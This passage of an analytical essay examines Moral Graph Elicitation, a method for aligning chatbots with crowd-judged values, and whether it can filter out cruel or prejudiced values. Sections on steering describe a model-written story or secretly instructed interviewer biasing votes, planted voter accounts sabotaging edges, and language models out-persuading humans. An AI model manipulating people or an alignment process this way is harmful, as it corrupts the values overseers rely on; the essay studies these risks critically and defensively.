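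If the model with the moral graph advised against spanking more often than the other two, asking people for their reasons and comparing how wise those reasons were would have overcome a judgment that most of the crowd shared. If it advised spanking about as often as the parents approved of it, the interviews and the vote would have failed to filter out the prejudice. If all three versions advised against spanking, the result would be inconclusive, because GPT-4 might have given that advice without the crowd's input.

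## Can the people who would be harmed make their judgment count?

A crowd that shares a prejudice may still include a few people who have suffered from it. In 1958, a Black man with a white wife could have told the advice columnist more about interracial marriage than most of the 94% who disapproved of it. MGE's designers hope that people like him will have more influence than their share of the crowd would give them.

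Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that minority values were likely to do well because "minorities possess unique insights about various situations that involve them". It counted anyone with unusual experience as a minority. Its examples include the doctor with the good bedside manner, a rabbi who knows how to console a child, and people without a bank account or health insurance. These people have faced difficulties that others haven't, so their values may already balance concerns that others overlook. Other voters don't need the same experience, as long as they recognise a better value when they read it.

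Suppose a mother asks ChatGPT about her four-year-old, who has to spend a month in hospital. The nurses say visits upset the girl, because she cries for an hour after each one. One participant, whose card is "Staying Through the Tears", spent a month alone in hospital at the same age. He remembers that he stopped crying after a week because he concluded nobody was coming. Many parents would never have thought of this, but would see at once that he was right. It may also help that voters judge a card and a story without meeting the person behind them, because someone who would never take a prisoner's advice in person might accept it when reading it on a card.

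But a ward sister with twenty years' experience could take part too. She has watched hundreds of children cry after visits and go quiet when the visits stop, and her card is "Letting Her Settle". She knows far more about children in hospital than he does, but she isn't well placed to find out why they go quiet.

### How one arrow can decide the winner

The designers rank cards with PageRank because it lets one person's vote build on another's. Klingefjord and colleagues compare it to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone in the world to name the best person they know for the job and then follow the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate. The search might end with someone most people have never heard of.

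The method ranks each card by the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on it. Most of the time, she follows an arrow from her current card to a wiser one. Occasionally, and whenever no arrow leads onward, she jumps to a random card. The chance that she follows an available arrow is called the damping factor and is usually 0.85.

Suppose the hospital question produces four cards. Participants agree that "Preparing Her for Each Goodbye" is wiser than both "Keeping to the Ward's Routine" and "Putting On a Brave Face". They then agree that "Staying Through the Tears" is wiser than "Preparing Her for Each Goodbye".

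The reader reaches every card equally often by jumping, so each card starts with one unit. The two cards at the bottom get nothing more. "Preparing Her for Each Goodbye" gets another 0.85 from each of them, which brings it to 2.7. "Staying Through the Tears" adds 0.85 × 2.7 to its own unit, which brings it to about 3.3. The total is about 8 units, and dividing each card's units by the exact total gives the shares in the table. The last column shows what happens if voters reject the final arrow.

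| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Share | Share without the final arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the Ward's Routine | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Putting On a Brave Face | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Preparing Her for Each Goodbye | 2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Staying Through the Tears | 1 | 0.41 | 0.175 |

"Staying Through the Tears" wins with a single arrow, even if only one person in the sample wrote it. It would win with any damping factor above 0.5. Below that, "Preparing Her for Each Goodbye" would win because it has more arrows. The designers' choice of damping factor can therefore decide whether a little-known value beats a better-known one.

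The ward sister's card, "Letting Her Settle", would have the mother stay away until her daughter is well. If it replaced his card and voters approved the arrow to it from "Preparing Her for Each Goodbye", it would get the same 0.41. PageRank uses only the arrows, so it can raise a rare cruel value as far as a rare humane one.

The outcome then depends on the few people who vote on the last arrow. With 15 voters under the stricter rule, a second objector would move "Staying Through the Tears" from first place to joint last. The same two objectors could have stopped the ward sister's card, so it matters a great deal who they are.

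A ranking of only four cards could occur in practice, because the designers find the winners separately for each context. The trial's 100 edges covered three questions, and a question can have several contexts, so some rankings probably depended on only a handful of edges. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, the designers acknowledge that a moral graph might need to be bigger than they expect to improve much on existing methods.

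The paper doesn't give the damping factor or specify whether a unanimous arrow counts for more than one that barely passed. The Meaning Alignment Institute refers readers to the project's code for how it aggregates the graph. In the hospital example, giving popular arrows extra weight would make no difference under the standard method, which divides a card's rank among the arrows leaving it. No card in the example has more than one outgoing arrow, so under the simple majority rule an arrow that passed by eight votes to seven would carry as much rank as a unanimous one.

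PageRank also passes votes along chains, as in the 1958 example, so it assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one step to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence is the 89% figure, which may show only that people thought the placement was fair. A value that comes from rare experience will often be several steps away from where most people start, so it depends on this assumption more than most values do.

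### One value about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues looked to the abortion question for evidence that the values of people with relevant experience rise to the top. They had a language model search the interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. As they added edges from more participants, this value climbed to the top under PageRank. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, it slipped slightly.

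So PageRank can pick a different winner than a vote count would, and here the difference helped a value that experienced people often held. The abstract claims that this happens "often", but the paper tracks the progress of only this one value.

The other 19 values accounted for 78% of those conversations, and the paper doesn't report how they did. The most common value was a better choice than whichever one had risen furthest, but it was also the one the process was least likely to overlook. If only one of the 60 had noticed some harm in the usual advice, her card would have been a harder and more useful test.

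These participants may not have been much of a minority either. If the 500 had divided evenly among the three questions, about 167 would have answered the one about abortion, and this group of 60 would have been more than a third of them. If the 85 values had also divided evenly, about 28 would have been for abortion, and this group produced 20. If the real numbers were close to these, at least one of the group's values was likely to come near the top. People without the experience may also have written "Informed Autonomy". If it was just as common among them, its rise had little to do with expertise.

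Experience didn't lead everyone to the same value either. The Christian woman in the published interview was probably among the 60 found by the search, because she had once been ready to have an abortion. She now opposes abortion, and her card lost to another card about faith. Some readers will think the voters ignored an expert, and others will think they found something wiser. Her experience can't settle which readers are right, because other people with similar experience disagree with her.

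Someone could use the published data to compare all 20 values with the values that came only from people who hadn't mentioned such an experience. If the 20 values gained more from PageRank on average, that would support the hypothesis much better than one success does.

### Two people in a hundred

Many groups that suffer from a prejudice are far smaller than this. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a random panel of ten includes none of its members is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For the 15 people who vote on a typical edge, it is about 74%.

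Even if one of them is on the panel, her objection alone can't remove an edge. The stricter rule would require two of them among the 15, which happens only about 3.5% of the time. Under a simple majority, they could almost never remove an edge.

Adding participants would ensure that the group is present, but not that it can protect itself. About 20 of every 1,000 voters would be members, and if all 20 objected to a cruel value, they would be only 2% of the vote, far too few to block it even under the stricter rule. They would have to persuade other voters, which is hardest when most of those voters share the prejudice.

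The designers' way of choosing stories helps a little. It matches stories to people's own values, so members of a small group who write about the same thing may vote on the same edges, and could make up far more than 2% of the voters there. It also takes only one person to get a card into the graph, and a random sample of 500 would include about ten members of a group that size. A small group can therefore propose a value much more easily than it can veto one.

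But the people who would be harmed have to be in the sample. Matching the sample by age, sex and political affiliation doesn't guarantee the right share of, for example, disabled people or people who sleep in shelters, who may be hard to reach through a website. The institute hoped to test income levels and other factors later.

The interview also has to capture their judgment well. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute worried that describing one's values takes more introspection than stating a preference, which might favor some people over others. It also worried that participants with more education or better English might get better cards, and that others might get frustrated and give up. One of the migrant labourers who sleep in the foreman's unheated shed might type two lines about the cold on a borrowed phone and get a card about the importance of comfort. The foreman,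 who can talk fluently about what he owes his men, would get a much more impressive card.

### Victims who can't take part

Random sampling can't include people who aren't allowed to take part. Prolific accepts only adults, so no child voted in the trial, not even on the homework question. All the participants had once been children, and some no doubt remembered how it felt. But they may have drawn opposite lessons from it, like the two readers of the boarding-school story.

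Foreigners were missing too, which probably made little difference to the advice about homework. It would matter more if a factory manager asked ChatGPT where to send old batteries cheaply, because the people living next to the dump might be on another continent. The designers could recruit abroad. In principle they could also include prisoners, though the prison would have to agree, and a prisoner might worry that the guards would read what he wrote about them.

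Animals can't take part, so they depend entirely on witnesses. If a farmer asks how to stop his pigs biting each other's tails, a vet or a slaughterhouse worker may know more than most people about what the pigs go through. But someone who sees an injury every day may have stopped noticing it, or may lose her job if she talks about it. Most of the voters who judge her card will benefit from cheap bacon and have nothing to lose if they reject it.

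It isn't always clear who counts as an absent victim. For the woman in the abortion interview, the main victim was an unborn child, who had no vote. Many other participants would deny that there was any such victim. The designers can't settle this by recruiting differently, because it is part of what the participants disagree about.

### How the excluded made themselves heard

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that the powerful can correct this sort of mistake by talking among themselves. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a lecture on how Britain came to abolish slavery, she argues that power distorts people's moral judgment. People who can safely ignore the complaints of those below them easily confuse what suits them with what is right, and more discussion among themselves may only give them better excuses. In her view, the correction came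 through contention, which includes every way of pressing a moral claim on people who would rather not hear it, from arguments and petitions to open rebellion.

Enslaved people took part in ending slavery without waiting to be asked their opinion. Tens of thousands of them rose up in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and less than two years later Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. The rising was not the only cause, but it made slavery much harder for people in Britain to ignore.

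Anderson's argument is awkward for MGE because its designers deliberately exclude most forms of contention and want participants to set aside the interests of their own group. That is a good thing to ask of a plantation owner, but an enslaved woman's demand for freedom is right even though it serves her group's interest. A procedure that treats her demand and the owner's as the same kind of self-interest will remove the most important thing she has to say.

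Persistent opposition also has a different effect in MGE than in public campaigns, which can keep a question open for decades until everyone else has to deal with it. Enough objections in MGE only remove an arrow. This is better than giving the chatbot cruel guidance, but it doesn't require anyone to answer the objections.

But abolition also needed persuasion. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy, published the story of his life in 1789 and travelled around Britain selling it. Many of his readers had no experience of slavery, and he gave them a reason to care about it. The institute hopes that a good card will do something similar. MGE wouldn't stop anyone from campaigning, and its designers could run it again once campaigners had changed people's minds. But the moral graph would then be recording progress the campaign had already made, and until the rerun, the chatbot would keep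 giving the old advice.

### Reserving places for the people affected

The designers' best reply is that they could recruit more of the people who would be harmed. For the hospital question, they might reserve five of the 15 places on every edge for adults who had spent weeks in hospital as children. Under the stricter rule, any two of the five could stop "Letting Her Settle" from rising. The five couldn't push their own card to the top, because the other ten would still have to accept it. This seems sensible because it protects a small group without letting it dictate to everyone else.

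*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* addresses a related problem in models that learn from people's ratings of their answers. The raters are usually whoever was easy to recruit, so some groups have too much influence and others too little. The paper proposes either training only on the ratings of a panel drawn by lot to fill quotas, as for a citizens' assembly, or keeping everyone's ratings but weighting them differently. Either could correct a sample that leaves out the poor or the old. But if the quotas simply match the population, a group of 2% still gets 2% of the influence. To protect such a group in MGE, the designers would have to give it far more influence than its share of the population.

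The result for "Informed Autonomy" gives some reason to think reserving places could work. If people who had had or considered an abortion really made up a third of those answering the question, the trial already resembled one with reserved places. In that case, though, the result is weak evidence that a small group's value would rise without reserved places.

Reserving places means deciding who is affected, and Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid decisions of this kind. They object to choosing experts in advance because it prevents the process from recognising new ones. The ward sister could reasonably ask for a place too, since she has to comfort the girl when her mother leaves. People might lie about their past to get a place. And designers who share their society's prejudices may not think of the people those prejudices hurt.

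The designers could leave part of the decision to the participants. In a first round, everyone would read the cards and name anybody who might suffer if people lived by them. The designers would then recruit those people for a second round and reserve places for them. This would let a single participant bring in a group that nobody else had thought of, whereas in the present version she would need most of the other voters to agree with her. If one person read "Letting Her Settle" and thought the girl might suffer, the designers could recruit adults who had once been left to settle.

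This wouldn't work for victims who can never speak for themselves. The designers would have to appoint someone to vote on the pigs' behalf, and a farmer would cast that vote very differently from an animal rights campaigner.

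## Can the judgments be steered?

Before participants vote on whether one value is wiser than another, they read a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change between them look like progress. If people tend to agree with any well-written story, their votes depend more on the story than on the two values, and a story can make a cruel value look wiser as easily as a kind one.

Klingefjord and colleagues say an obvious drawback of the method is that it is susceptible to bias in the model. They also write that "more work is needed" on how far participants "can be swayed one way or another by a convincing story".

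### How the curiosity story came about

GPT-4 writes the stories while participants are still taking part. For each pair of values, it works through a series of prompts, such as the six for "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity."

The first prompt produced the shared aim of achievement and personal growth. The answer to the second, about what the narrator now understood about discipline, was that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. The next three were about how entries on the discipline card had changed. The answers replaced examples of disciplined people with people whose curiosity had led them to great things, and strategies for instilling discipline with guiding someone towards their passions. They kept the sense of achievement but described it as more fulfilling when it came from following an interest. Finally, GPT-4 turned these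 answers into a story of about 110 words, which participants read beside the two cards.

The outcome was already set in favor of curiosity by the second step. The prompt for that step asked what the narrator had learned, which assumes that he had learned something, although nothing had happened to him yet. His exhaustion and his conversation about astronomy appear only in the finished story, where they illustrate a conclusion that GPT-4 had generated without them.

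Readers can't dispute these events, because the narrator doesn't exist. The story also doesn't return to the parent's question. The narrator discovers that he can read about astronomy for hours without discipline, but the boy can already spend hours at his computer without it, which is what his parent is complaining about. Curiosity may still be the better approach, but the story wouldn't help a reader work through doubts about it.

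Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people learn from each other before they vote. In most deliberations, however, someone would have defended discipline, while participants in MGE read only the case for giving it up.

GPT-4's influence might well make the graph kinder. If its training makes it favor gentle advice, most of its stories may lead from a harsh value to a gentle one, and participants may accept changes they would never have thought of themselves. This would be good for the boy, but GPT-4's training would then be filtering out the cruel values, rather than the participants' judgment. Someone who used a different model or rewrote the prompts could produce stories that lead from gentle values to harsh ones.

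### The same story told backwards

Suppose the narrator used to follow whatever interested him. He read about astronomy, dropped it for the guitar, and dropped the guitar when the chords got difficult. A friend who played well told him she practised for twenty minutes every morning whether she felt like it or not. He tried this, and a year later he could play the songs he had given up on. He concluded that discipline had brought him the achievement he had always hoped curiosity would bring.

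This story fits the designers' definition of a gain in wisdom as well as the original does. To find out how much the story affects the judgments, the designers could write a story in each direction for every pair of values, show each version to a random half of the participants, and ask everyone whether the narrator became wiser.

Suppose, as a simple case, that some readers say yes to any well-written story, while the rest consider only the two values and always answer yes or no. The first group would say yes to both versions, and the second would say yes to one and no to the other. The two percentages of yes votes would then add up to 100% plus the percentage of readers in the first group.

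| Yes to the move to curiosity | Yes to the move to discipline | Readers who follow any story | Share of the others who prefer curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

If participants read only the first version, the result is 90% in all three rows. The designers would draw the same arrow each time, even though the readers who considered the values were evenly divided in the last row. In the trial, disagreement removed only two of 71 potential edges. This near-total agreement could therefore mean that participants judged alike or that the stories were persuasive.

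People who say yes to both versions aren't necessarily gullible. A man who has exhausted himself with routines may need more curiosity, and a man who never finishes anything may need more discipline, so both narrators might have become wiser. If so, neither value is wiser than the other when motivation is an issue, and the graph should have no arrow between them. Any arrow would come from which man GPT-4 wrote about.

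A version of this test with a cruel value would be even more useful. In the imaginary town where most parents approve of shaming a lazy child, half the parents could read about a mother who gives up shaming for patience, and the other half about a mother who gives up patience for shaming. If 85% approved of each change, the result would depend on which story they read. If 85% approved of the first and only 10% of the second, the parents would have rejected a persuasive story because of something they already believed, which would be good evidence of a moral filter.

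Such a test needn't be larger than the original trial. With 25 readers for each version, 30 pairs would take 1,500 votes, which 500 people could cast.

Klingefjord and colleagues report no test of this kind. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the two edges it dropped for disagreement as "bidirectional". This might mean that GPT-4 had written stories in both directions for those pairs, or only that the voters were split. The designers have published their code and data, so someone could check which it was. They also report that participants saw neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment as the better option. If participants had read a persuasive story about that pair and still rejected its conclusion, that would be some evidence that they don't agree with everything they read, but the paper doesn't include such a story.

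One commenter on the designers' LessWrong post, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, said their biggest question was whether the designers had data on how the results change when the process does. The commenter also warned that optimising text heavily to score well on particular values would give the model producing it an incentive to manipulate people. The same could happen with the stories if the designers kept revising the prompts until more participants said yes, because this would select for persuasive stories whether or not the changes they described were wise.

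The designers hope that an AI much more intelligent than people could one day propose new values and edges for humans to check. For this to work, the Meaning Alignment Institute writes, the AI's moral reasoning must be "hard to counterfeit", so that it can't produce an argument that "sounds good" for whatever change it proposes. MGE already needs this to be true of GPT-4, a model from 2023. It would be false if participants approved of both versions of the astronomy story.

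### Why more voters don't solve the problem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. People who all read the same story can still misinterpret it independently, and a large group will average out those mistakes, but not a mistake in the story itself.

For example, suppose that for a certain kind of question, 80% of GPT-4's stories favor the wiser value, and participants know only what they read about the question. A reader who always saw which value the story supported would be right 80% of the time. If real readers are less careful and reach that reader's verdict only 70% of the time, a single participant is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. The table compares the majority verdict of a group of these participants with that of a group whose members are also each right 62% of the time but rely on separate evidence.

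| Voters | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, one shared story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 15 | 83% | 77% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

With a million voters, the first group would almost certainly be right, while the second would still be right only 80% of the time. Beyond a certain size, adding voters only makes the result a more reliable measure of what the story suggests.

Real participants also have their own experience. Most people know something about children and homework, so the limit on that question is probably much looser than in this example. The limit is tighter for values that come from unusual experience. Klingefjord and colleagues were pleased that participants could judge moral reasoning without having had the experience behind it, but participants with less relevant experience depend more on the story. A voter who has never seen a small child left alone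 in hospital knows little about it apart from what GPT-4 wrote.

Adding stories would therefore help more than adding voters. If each of 15 participants read a different person's account, a misleading account would affect only one vote. The designers make a similar suggestion, that real changes of heart from participants' own conversations might one day replace the generated stories. Real accounts would also contain details that GPT-4 wouldn't generate. But people have sincerely moved towards cruel values too, and GPT-4 could still steer the vote if it chose which accounts to show.

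### How persuasive are language models?

GPT-4 is old, and a new run of MGE would probably use a more capable model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations in total, that compared recent models with skilled human persuaders. The humans included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

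In the first two experiments, a conversation with a model moved people's attitudes by 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the models'. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments, their effect was still 4.1 points smaller.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the model increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

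Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won mainly by supplying more information. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

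The group's earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also found that information mattered most. In its large experiments, models' persuasiveness depended much more on how many facts they gave than on their size or on tailoring to the individual, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

If this is the main reason, MGE's stories should be much less persuasive than these conversations. The astronomy story contains hardly any checkable claims, and readers can't get answers to their objections. MGE does some tailoring by showing people the stories closest to their own values, but the evidence on tailoring is mixed. The same review cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

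On the other hand, MGE's voters have less basis for resisting persuasion. Someone who talks to a model about taxes may already have an opinion and facts to support it, but readers know the man who likes astronomy only from the story. They also lose nothing by agreeing that he became wiser, whereas the donors had to give money. So we can't use these experiments to estimate what share of MGE's verdicts follow the story. They measured average changes in attitudes and donations, and no participant judged whether a person had become wiser.

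The models' effect on attitudes also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about elections months away, but less so about MGE, because participants vote within minutes of reading the story and the graph keeps their votes. If a story's effect fades in the same way, the graph could keep a judgment that many voters no longer share. The designers could check by asking the same people again a few months later, without the story.

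The interview resembles the experiments more closely than the stories do. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, and MGE takes about 15 in total, much of it spent typing to a chatbot. MGE's interviewer is told to find out what people care about, but it also influences what ends up on their cards. If whoever ran MGE secretly told it to lead people towards a particular value, it would be in much the same position as the models that beat the debaters.

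### Planting voters

Someone who wanted a cruel value to win could supply voters himself instead of persuading anyone. In the earlier example of the mother whose four-year-old has to spend a month in hospital, a hospital manager might want to cut visiting hours and have chatbots tell parents to stay away. He could arrange for ten accounts to join a trial of 500 people so that "Letting Her Settle" rises and "Staying Through the Tears" falls.

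Ten accounts are only 2% of the sample, but MGE shows people the stories closest to their own values. If all ten write about children settling on the ward, they may well read the same three stories. They could then cast ten votes on each of three edges, while the average edge in the trial had at most 15 votes.

How much this achieves depends on the rule for keeping edges. Suppose five of the 15 genuine voters on an edge favor "Letting Her Settle" and ten oppose it. Under a simple majority, the manager would need six accounts to win the vote 11 to 10. Under the stricter rule, with its 10% limit on opposition, he would need 86.

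But the stricter rule makes sabotage very easy. If all 15 genuine voters approve the arrow to "Staying Through the Tears", two planted objectors make up 12% of the vote and remove it. A single missing arrow can change which value ranks first, so the manager could use two accounts to keep the humane value from winning. The manager would still need dozens of accounts to get the cruel value an arrow of its own.

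The accounts could belong to real people, such as employees whom the manager has asked for a favor, or be run by a language model. Their judgments would all favor the same side, and no organised group would oppose them, so no cycle would reveal the accounts.

The designers could make this much harder by assigning voters to edges at random. The manager's ten accounts would then cast only about 0.3 of the 15 votes on an average edge. But random assignment would also spread out across edges the adults who once spent weeks in hospital, and they are more likely to protect the girl if they vote together.

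Inviting people at random from a reliable list of residents would help too, because the manager couldn't choose who was on it. But this would be hard to do with the billions of people the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes might take part. A fixed number of false accounts matters less in a bigger crowd, but someone could easily create more with a language model.

### The designers' case for robustness

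Klingefjord and colleagues call a set of values robust if it is hard for "a resourceful third party" to influence. They think MGE does well by this standard because people's own choices are harder to fake than their opinions, outsiders can audit the process, and ideological participants still felt that it represented them.

The first reason is plausible for people who aren't trying to cheat. Only someone who has lived by a value knows what it makes a person notice. A rousing speech might get someone to repeat a slogan, but it wouldn't give them years of experience to describe. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that a marketing campaign would struggle to get its slogan into the graph, because the interviewer keeps asking what lies behind the slogan.

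A long campaign could get around this by changing what people care about. Suppose a chain of strict boarding schools spends years publishing moving interviews with former pupils who are grateful for their beatings. A father who has watched these might sincerely remember his own childhood differently and start to treat his son more harshly. He could then give the interviewer a story from his own life when asked for one.

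Language models are an even bigger problem for the claim that values are hard to fabricate. MGE relies on GPT-4 to invent the exhausted narrator and his friend, and to make his change of heart believable. A model that can do this can also invent a month in hospital for one of the manager's accounts. The interviewer would help, since it writes the card and can add details the participant never mentioned.

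Besides, experience matters only when people describe their own values. Voting on an edge only requires clicking an answer, so the manager's employees could write honestly about something close to the hospital question and still vote as he told them to.

In the survey, ideological participants were as likely as anyone else to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. This shows that they didn't feel the process had tricked them, but the graph could still be easy to influence, because someone who has fallen for the boarding schools' campaign would also say that his card expresses what he cares about.

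Klingefjord and colleagues claim robustness only against well-meaning people who have picked up a slogan without thinking much about it, and they leave hackers and "sophisticated bad actors" for later work. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that a robust process would stop manipulation through money, rhetoric or hacking. The trial tested none of these directly, and its participants had little reason to cheat, since nobody was going to run a popular chatbot on their graph. People like the hospital manager would have a much stronger reason to cheat if the graph determined what millions of parents hear.

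Auditing is probably the designers' best defence against steering, especially by whoever runs the process. The institute suggests that an outside group could check how the interviews became cards. It also argues that an AI company would find it hard to overemphasise a value that suited its business, because people can read the graph. This readability is an advantage over training a model on thousands of unexplained ratings. An auditor with access to the stories could also count how many describe a move towards gentler values and how many towards harsher ones.

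A company could bias the stories without making any card look suspicious. It might have the model write warmly about people who learned to work through their problems with a chatbot, and never about people who learned to call a friend. Every vote on those stories could be genuine, and an auditor who compared the graph with the votes would find no errors. To discover the bias, the auditor would have to identify what kinds of stories the model never wrote and try them on a new group of voters.

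## Must a limit on cruelty come from outside the vote?

To limit cruelty, a chatbot's developer could rule out certain kinds of advice before the vote and use the moral graph only within those limits. Whether it should depends partly on how well crowds' judgments match a standard the crowds didn't write. Researchers have measured this, though with methods other than MGE.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

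*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one round, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, or swerve and kill three passengers, one of them a boy. Players click on the outcome they prefer. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices.

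Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, and they had a weaker preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Nearly 493,000 players filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues split them into two groups by each of these traits, both groups leaned the same way on every preference in the study. A check for agreement across political lines would therefore have found it even on sparing executives over homeless people.

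Germany had already ruled out such preferences in its 2017 ethics rules for automated driving, which forbid any distinction between possible victims based on personal features such as age. A 14-member commission recommended this, and the transport ministry adopted it, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

The players weren't necessarily cruel. A player who would save a child over an old man because the child has longer left to live bears the old man no ill will, and the German rule isn't obviously right to forbid that reasoning. Choosing the homeless man to die is harder to defend without assuming that his life is worth less.

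Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that players expressed these preferences because the game gave them no way to refuse. They put similar questions to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose to have the car treat both groups equally when that option was available.

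Awad and colleagues point out, in a reply printed with the comment, that the equal option was the only one without the word "kill". Bigman and Gray had also tried a blunter wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell on several questions, but 84.7% still wanted the car to ignore social status.

The reply also reports how players of the game set optional sliders for each preference after making their 13 choices. Each slider had equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 players moved at least one. The most common setting for social status was equal treatment, although choices in the game had favored the executives. On age, players still clearly favored the young.

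On status, the German rule matches what people say they want when asked directly. It would protect the homeless man from choices that most players would probably disown. But on age, the rule may override a preference that many people really hold, and Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

The slider result suggests adding an answer option to MGE. Participants comparing two cards can say that neither is wiser or that they aren't sure, but they can't say that a consideration on one card, such as a person's social rank, shouldn't count at all. Some prejudices might disappear if they could.

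### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its chatbots using a constitution, which is a list of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write one on pol.is. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. MGE's designers later repeated the study.

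The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, Huang and colleagues estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it, then multiplied the two chances. Statements scoring above about 0.723 went into the constitution. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.57 and the statement fails. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% of each to agree.

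The process requires much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". A bare majority in each group would score only about 0.26. The score protects each group from values that only the other supports, but it doesn't protect anyone from cruel values that both support, because a statement with 95% support in each group scores 0.90 whether it is kind or cruel.

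Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. They compared the two on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. For instance, a model might be given a text about a grandfather and his grandson and asked which of them struggled with a phone. The answer isn't in the text, but a biased model would pick the grandfather. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics.

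It is encouraging that, on this test, ordinary people's principles worked better than Anthropic's own constitution, even though that constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

But the public wrote its constitution within limits. Moderators removed hateful and offensive statements, along with duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275. The researchers also started the discussion with 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Huang and colleagues doubt that these opening statements made much difference, because there were so many others. The moderation matters more here, but it kept hateful values out of the constitution only if participants would otherwise have approved some of them. Running the vote again with the hateful statements included would test this, though it would mean asking people to read insults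 about themselves.

### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of difficult requests. It compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

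OpenAI adopted some changes that the answers pointed to and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, describes three of these decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but the company refused because it feared individual targeting on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed allowing it until the company had worked out the safeguards.

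The refusal shows one good reason for a limit that doesn't depend on anyone having bad values. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers without necessarily considering the wider social effects. A woman may find one message tailored to her neighbour helpful, but she can't tell from it how ten million such messages would affect an election.

None of these decisions was about cruelty, but a follow-up comes closer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria that participants in the same study had rated or written for each request. One request came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The ratings went against helping him, even within the law. They favored a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold him. (A criterion that a participant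 had added was rated only by that participant, so the full list doesn't always show what the crowd thought.)

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. Under the manager's list, the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage advertising the job to men only. The moral objection is missing, perhaps because it had a lower rating than the others or clashed with them. Two of the four criteria appeal to the manager's own interests, and none requires the model to tell him that discrimination is wrong.

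The crowd still opposed the prejudice. Hitzig and colleagues also scored several versions of GPT-5 against the participants' criteria, and an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. So on the requests in this study, the public's wishes mostly agreed with a developer's limits on harm.

All three crowds lived in societies where many people already rejected sexism and contempt for the poor, at least when asked, so a limit from outside the vote would have had little cruelty to stop.

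### The marked cup

The test is harder when the crowd doesn't reject the prejudice. In an imagined country, one hereditary group sweeps the streets, and most other people refuse to drink from a cup that a sweeper has used. Tea stalls in parts of India kept separate cups for Dalits, once called untouchables, for the same reason. A tea shop owner in the imagined country asks a chatbot what to do about a sweeper who has started coming in.

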